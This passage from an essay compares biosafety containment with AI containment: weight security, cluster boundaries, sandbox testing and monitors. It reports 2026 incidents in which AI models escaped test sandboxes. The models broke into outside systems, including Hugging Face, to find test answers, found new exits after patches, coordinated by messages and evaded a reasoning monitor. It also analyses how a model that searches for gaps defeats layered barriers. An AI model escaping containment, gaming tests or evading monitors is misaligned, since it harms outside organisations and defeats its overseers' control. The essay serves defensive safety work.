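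*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored how precisely 12 developers defined their containment measures in their published safety frameworks. The scoring, done in December 2025, covered protection against both theft and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out. Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, with nearly three pages that named specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40 percent each because they gave details for lower levels of capability but little for the highest. Meta scored 10 percent, and xAI and Naver scored zero.

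The ranking changes when companies are scored on stating what containment should achieve rather than on listing measures. The Emirati company G42 scored 90 percent on stated goals, and Google DeepMind scored 75 percent because it tied RAND's levels to specific capabilities. OpenAI scored 10 percent. Evidence that the measures would meet the goals was weak across the companies. Amazon scored highest on this, at 50 percent, for using formal methods to verify some of its controls, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

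These scores are based on published documents and predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. A company with excellent security could score zero by publishing nothing, and it might have a good reason, since details of its defences also help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting parts of its roadmap. But the need for secrecy does not explain why a company would leave out its security goal, because naming the attackers a system should withstand reveals little about how it withstands them. Without knowing the goal, outsiders cannot tell whether a second barrier is necessary or good enough.

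### A model spread over thousands of chips

The barriers described so far surround weights stored as a file. During training, there may be no single place to put such a barrier. A large model is spread over thousands of chips, which constantly exchange pieces of it over a very fast internal network. The same barriers cannot simply be placed around each chip, because training would halt if traffic between chips were limited to 1 megabyte a second or if a second person had to approve each exchange.

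Livestock researchers have the same difficulty with cattle, so in a BSL-3-Agriculture laboratory the room serves as the primary barrier. By analogy, the cluster (the group of connected chips) is the primary barrier for the weights and needs a further boundary outside it. The reasoning below relies on that analogy, and neither RAND nor the developers describe clusters in these terms.

If the edge of the cluster is the primary barrier, the developer should build it to that standard. The outbound limit, which was secondary for a stored file, is now part of the first barrier a thief would meet, and there is a strong case for enforcing it in hardware, as RAND recommends at SL4. The edge also needs its own test. RAND recommends, also at SL4, that the security team regularly try to smuggle the weights out, both manually and with automated tools, which is the closest equivalent to a livestock room's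 pressure decay test.

The developer then needs another boundary beyond the cluster. The company's wider network can provide one only if an attacker who gets out of the cluster still faces a real obstacle. If the same administrators, passwords and firewall software control both boundaries, they are nearly one barrier. A cluster connected directly to the internet would be like a standalone livestock laboratory with little containment outside its walls.

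Engineers who can log in to the cluster are like livestock researchers who share a room with infected animals. The researchers shower before they leave, and anything the engineers take out of the cluster needs a comparable check. This includes ordinary-looking files such as logs and test results, since part of the weights could be hidden in them.

The change can also go the other way, as it does when researchers switch from cattle to small animals housed in containment devices. Confidential computing could have the same effect for a cluster if it protected the weights on every chip and on the connections between chips at an acceptable speed. The primary barrier would then move back to the weights, and the edge of the cluster would become a backup.

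A running model may likewise need more access than a sandbox allows. Anthropic's current policy addresses AI systems that companies use extensively in their own research, with access to sensitive assets and opportunities to influence how their successors are trained. Such a model needs to read code, start experiments and use the cluster, which a tight sandbox would prevent. The development environment then becomes the model's primary barrier, just as the cluster has become the primary barrier for the weights. If the two share an outer boundary, one badly configured firewall could let a thief in and also allow the model to escape. The developer would need at least one barrier outside that boundary, with credentials that neither the cluster's administrators nor the model can use.

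## Where the analogy breaks

The analogy breaks in at least five ways. The most damaging is that a capable model can look for gaps in its barriers, whereas laboratory organisms drift, splash and leak. The others, in descending order, are that sandboxes are difficult to test, harm can enter from outside, copied weights are permanent, and companies build models to release them.

### Models that search for gaps

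A virus escapes a biosafety cabinet when air, liquid or a glove happens to carry it out. It may evolve resistance to a disinfectant over many generations, but it does not search for weaknesses in its containment. Delinea, which otherwise favours the analogy, concedes that an AI agent, or an attacker who feeds it instructions, can adapt to a known control in ways a virus cannot. It concludes that developers should evaluate their controls continuously rather than rely on a yearly audit.

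Two sets of incidents in 2026 show the difference. In the first, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). This resembles a laboratory accident, such as a cabinet whose exhaust has failed while its fan still runs. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, so there was little else to catch the mistake.

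OpenAI's incident in July has no laboratory counterpart, because a virus does not look for another way out when a laboratory repairs a leak. OpenAI's test environment was closed to the internet except through one internal service that supplied software. Models running with reduced safeguards found previously unknown flaws in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They had already reached the internet during earlier training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how staff responded to a crash of the service on 4 July by closing a known route and rebuilding the service. By 8 July the models had found another way out.

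Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and its investigators connected the two on 20 July. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know how much it mattered. The models also moved fast, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

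Anthropic discovered three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed them either. Only in August did Anthropic find a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The comparison with a laboratory accident fits Anthropic's cases less well than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September because the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish their task. When researchers replayed one incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was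 unambiguous. A misconfiguration gave the models a way out, as a containment fault might for a spore, but unlike a spore, a model then spent ten hours or more trying to break into other systems.

Adding a second barrier reduces risk less when a hazard can search for openings than when it meets them at random. Suppose that a barrier has 50 possible openings, such as settings that someone may have got wrong, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of being usable. A hazard that drifts against one of them at random gets through 1 time in 100, while a program that tries all 50 finds at least one usable opening about 39 times in 100 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A second, independent barrier of the same kind cuts the drifting hazard's chance of getting through a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, but it cuts the program's chance only to about 16 in 100.

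Detection becomes more valuable against a searcher. In the same example, closing half the openings in one barrier lowers the searcher's chance of success from 39 to about 22 in 100. Suppose the developer instead leaves all 50 openings in place, but each failed attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering an alarm that ends the run. The chance of success then falls to about 9 in 100, because most runs end before the program has tried many openings. The benefit is smaller if the developer restarts the program after an alarm, particularly if the program can use what it found in earlier runs. OpenAI's agents, which should have been working separately, left one another messages about what they had found.

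OpenAI had a monitoring system that read its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Biosecurity offers a partial answer to the problem of search, since it already plans for intelligent adversaries. A laboratory vets its staff and controls its keys because a thief will try more than one way in, and RAND's security levels are also based on what the attacker can do. These methods carry over to AI, but a laboratory's guards keep the thief away from the pathogen, whereas a model under test can be both the hazard and the adversary. It starts inside the primary barrier, and the test may require giving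 it tools. The closest human parallel is a dishonest employee, but a model can also run as thousands of copies at once.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect that AI agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

Biologists can also make the hazard itself safer by working with a weakened strain. The AI counterpart is to train a model to stop at the limits of its task. In a simulation of its most worrying incident, Anthropic found that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Even if the simulation is accurate, 30 percent is too high to justify relaxing the barriers.

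Despite this objection, a developer still needs one barrier at the model and another around it. But the developer can't multiply their failure rates to conclude that two fairly good barriers make an excellent one, or rely on failure rates measured on a hazard that does not search for weaknesses.

### Testing a cabinet and testing a sandbox

Certifiers can test a cabinet by measuring its airflow and checking its filters for leaks. An American standard, NSF/ANSI 49, has covered the design, manufacture and testing of Class II cabinets since 1976. According to *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards*, NSF, which publishes the standard, has accredited certifiers through written and practical examinations since 1993. A filter's efficiency is given for the particle size that is hardest to catch, so one figure covers every pathogen.

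A sandbox has no equivalent of that particle size. A sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, and even for a single model, a clean test doesn't rule out later escapes. If a model fails to escape in 1,000 independent attempts, its true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent per run (the usual 95 percent upper bound, 3 divided by the number of attempts). Over 141,006 runs, the number in Anthropic's first review, that rate would produce about 420 escapes. The bound also assumes that the model tries as hard to escape in the test as it does later.

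The closest equivalent to cabinet certification from an AI company is a set of practices that Anthropic published in August for organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should check the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. Before a run, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks are far more frequent than a yearly inspection, but testers carry them out on their own sandbox, and no accredited outsider has to approve it.

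Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for another way to finish it. Certifying a biosafety cabinet requires no similar check, because a virus has no goals. OpenAI's incident supports Anthropic's advice. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

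The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the nearest thing to a public standard for sandboxes in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. The agencies recommend that developers have both people and AI systems attack the controls before putting them into use. They also recommend that developers verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting agents resume, which is directly relevant to OpenAI's restart in July. However, the practices are voluntary and are not a certification scheme like NSF/ANSI 49.

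Even a perfect sandbox test would not show how strong the sandbox needs to be. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling and can look up how it spreads, but a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it, and needs containment before the results are in. Delinea lists this problem among its own objections, noting that no standard risk assessment yet matches an agent and task to a level of containment, so it calls its map "a useful heuristic, not a certified methodology". NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do without it. That guidance may help developers judge the hazard, but it would not test the sandbox.

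A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its set-up. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. BMBL's risk assessments recognise that the same pathogen can pose different risks in different procedures, but a pathogen's behaviour does not change with the wording of its label.

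Clinical laboratories face part of this problem every day. A technician who opens a tube of blood may not know what it contains, so the laboratory treats every sample as potentially infectious and moves the work to stricter containment if something dangerous grows. A developer could likewise start each new model in strict containment and relax it as evidence came in. This answer is good but incomplete, because an unknown sample usually contains an organism already described, while a company trains a new model to do things that earlier models could not. Tests can also miss the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

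This difference ranks second because it removes much of the evidence for how strong a barrier is and should be. Developers can compensate by using more containment than they expect to need, though this has drawbacks.

### Harm that comes in from outside

According to Delinea, biocontainment is almost entirely about stopping pathogens from getting out, whereas an AI agent can be harmed by what it reads. A web page or document may contain instructions that turn the agent against its user. Delinea says that a BSL-4 suit has no equivalent to "the pathogen convinced the researcher to remove it".

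The first half of this objection overstates the difference. *Appendix A—Primary Containment for Biohazards* traces Class II cabinets to researchers who had begun growing viruses in sterile animal cells and needed to keep contamination out as well as the virus in. An AI sandbox can similarly check both what enters and what leaves.

A mould spore can ruin a lab experiment but cannot direct a virus to escape, whereas a message to an AI agent can influence what the agent does. In OpenAI's incident, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A filter cannot simply block all such messages, because many agents have to read text from outside or from other agents to do their work.

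Persuasion can also disable a second barrier. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its incidents. One kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor would have failed for the same reason, a common-cause failure. Another set, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The result favours at least one barrier that does not rely on the model's account of what it is doing, as Delinea recommends for its proxy.

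Developers therefore need a stricter definition of independence and an additional barrier at the model that checks where inputs come from and what requests they contain. Both fit within the scheme of primary and secondary barriers, so this difference leaves more of the scheme intact than the first two do.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot recover every copy. An escaped pathogen is also hard to recover, and is worse in one respect because it multiplies without human help. But the two need different things to spread, and different measures can stop them.

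A pathogen needs susceptible hosts and a route between them. An outbreak dies out if each case infects, on average, fewer than one other. Quarantine, vaccination and immunity all lower that number, and vets can also cull infected herds. Model weights need storage, and enough computing power to run. A file on a disk doesn't spread on its own, and a thief who spent heavily to get it may prefer not to share it. But the file doesn't weaken with time or run out of hosts, and no population becomes immune to it. Authorities can seize hardware, close cloud accounts and remove public downloads, but none of this reaches a copy on a disconnected disk if they don't know where it is.

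A model that reaches outside systems is easier to stop if its weights have not escaped. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by sending commands from OpenAI's test environment, so the company could stop the test runs. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. None of these measures would have affected a stolen copy. But stopping a model does not undo everything it has already done. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model published a harmful file that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour before the hosting site removed it.

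The permanence of copied weights is mostly a reason to add more barriers. A laboratory can count on public health services as a last defence outside its walls, but a developer guarding weights has little equivalent. Alarms therefore have to work while the copying is still going on. NIST, NSA and CISA accordingly tell developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone or something could copy the weights or run the model unmonitored.

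### Models built for release

Laboratories try to keep pathogens inside, while AI companies train most models to sell access to them or give them away. Some companies publish the weights, and it makes no sense to put a barrier around a file that anyone may download. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026.

The simplest reply is to limit the analogy to unreleased models and models that companies use internally. The analogy would still cover a lot, because a model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it. Anthropic and OpenAI had both removed some of their usual safeguards for the tests that went wrong, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

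For many models the limit is a little too strict. When a company sells access over the internet, customers receive answers but the weights stay on servers that the company or its partners control, so the barriers against theft matter as much after such a release as before. A rough parallel in biology is a factory that sells a weakened live vaccine and keeps its more dangerous cultures inside.

Open weights are the exception because publishing them permanently ends containment. The decision to publish is therefore the last safeguard, much as the test for live bacteria was the last safeguard on CDC's anthrax extracts. A developer could ask an outside evaluator for a second check, like the one CDC later required of receiving laboratories, but it would have to happen before publication because the developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.
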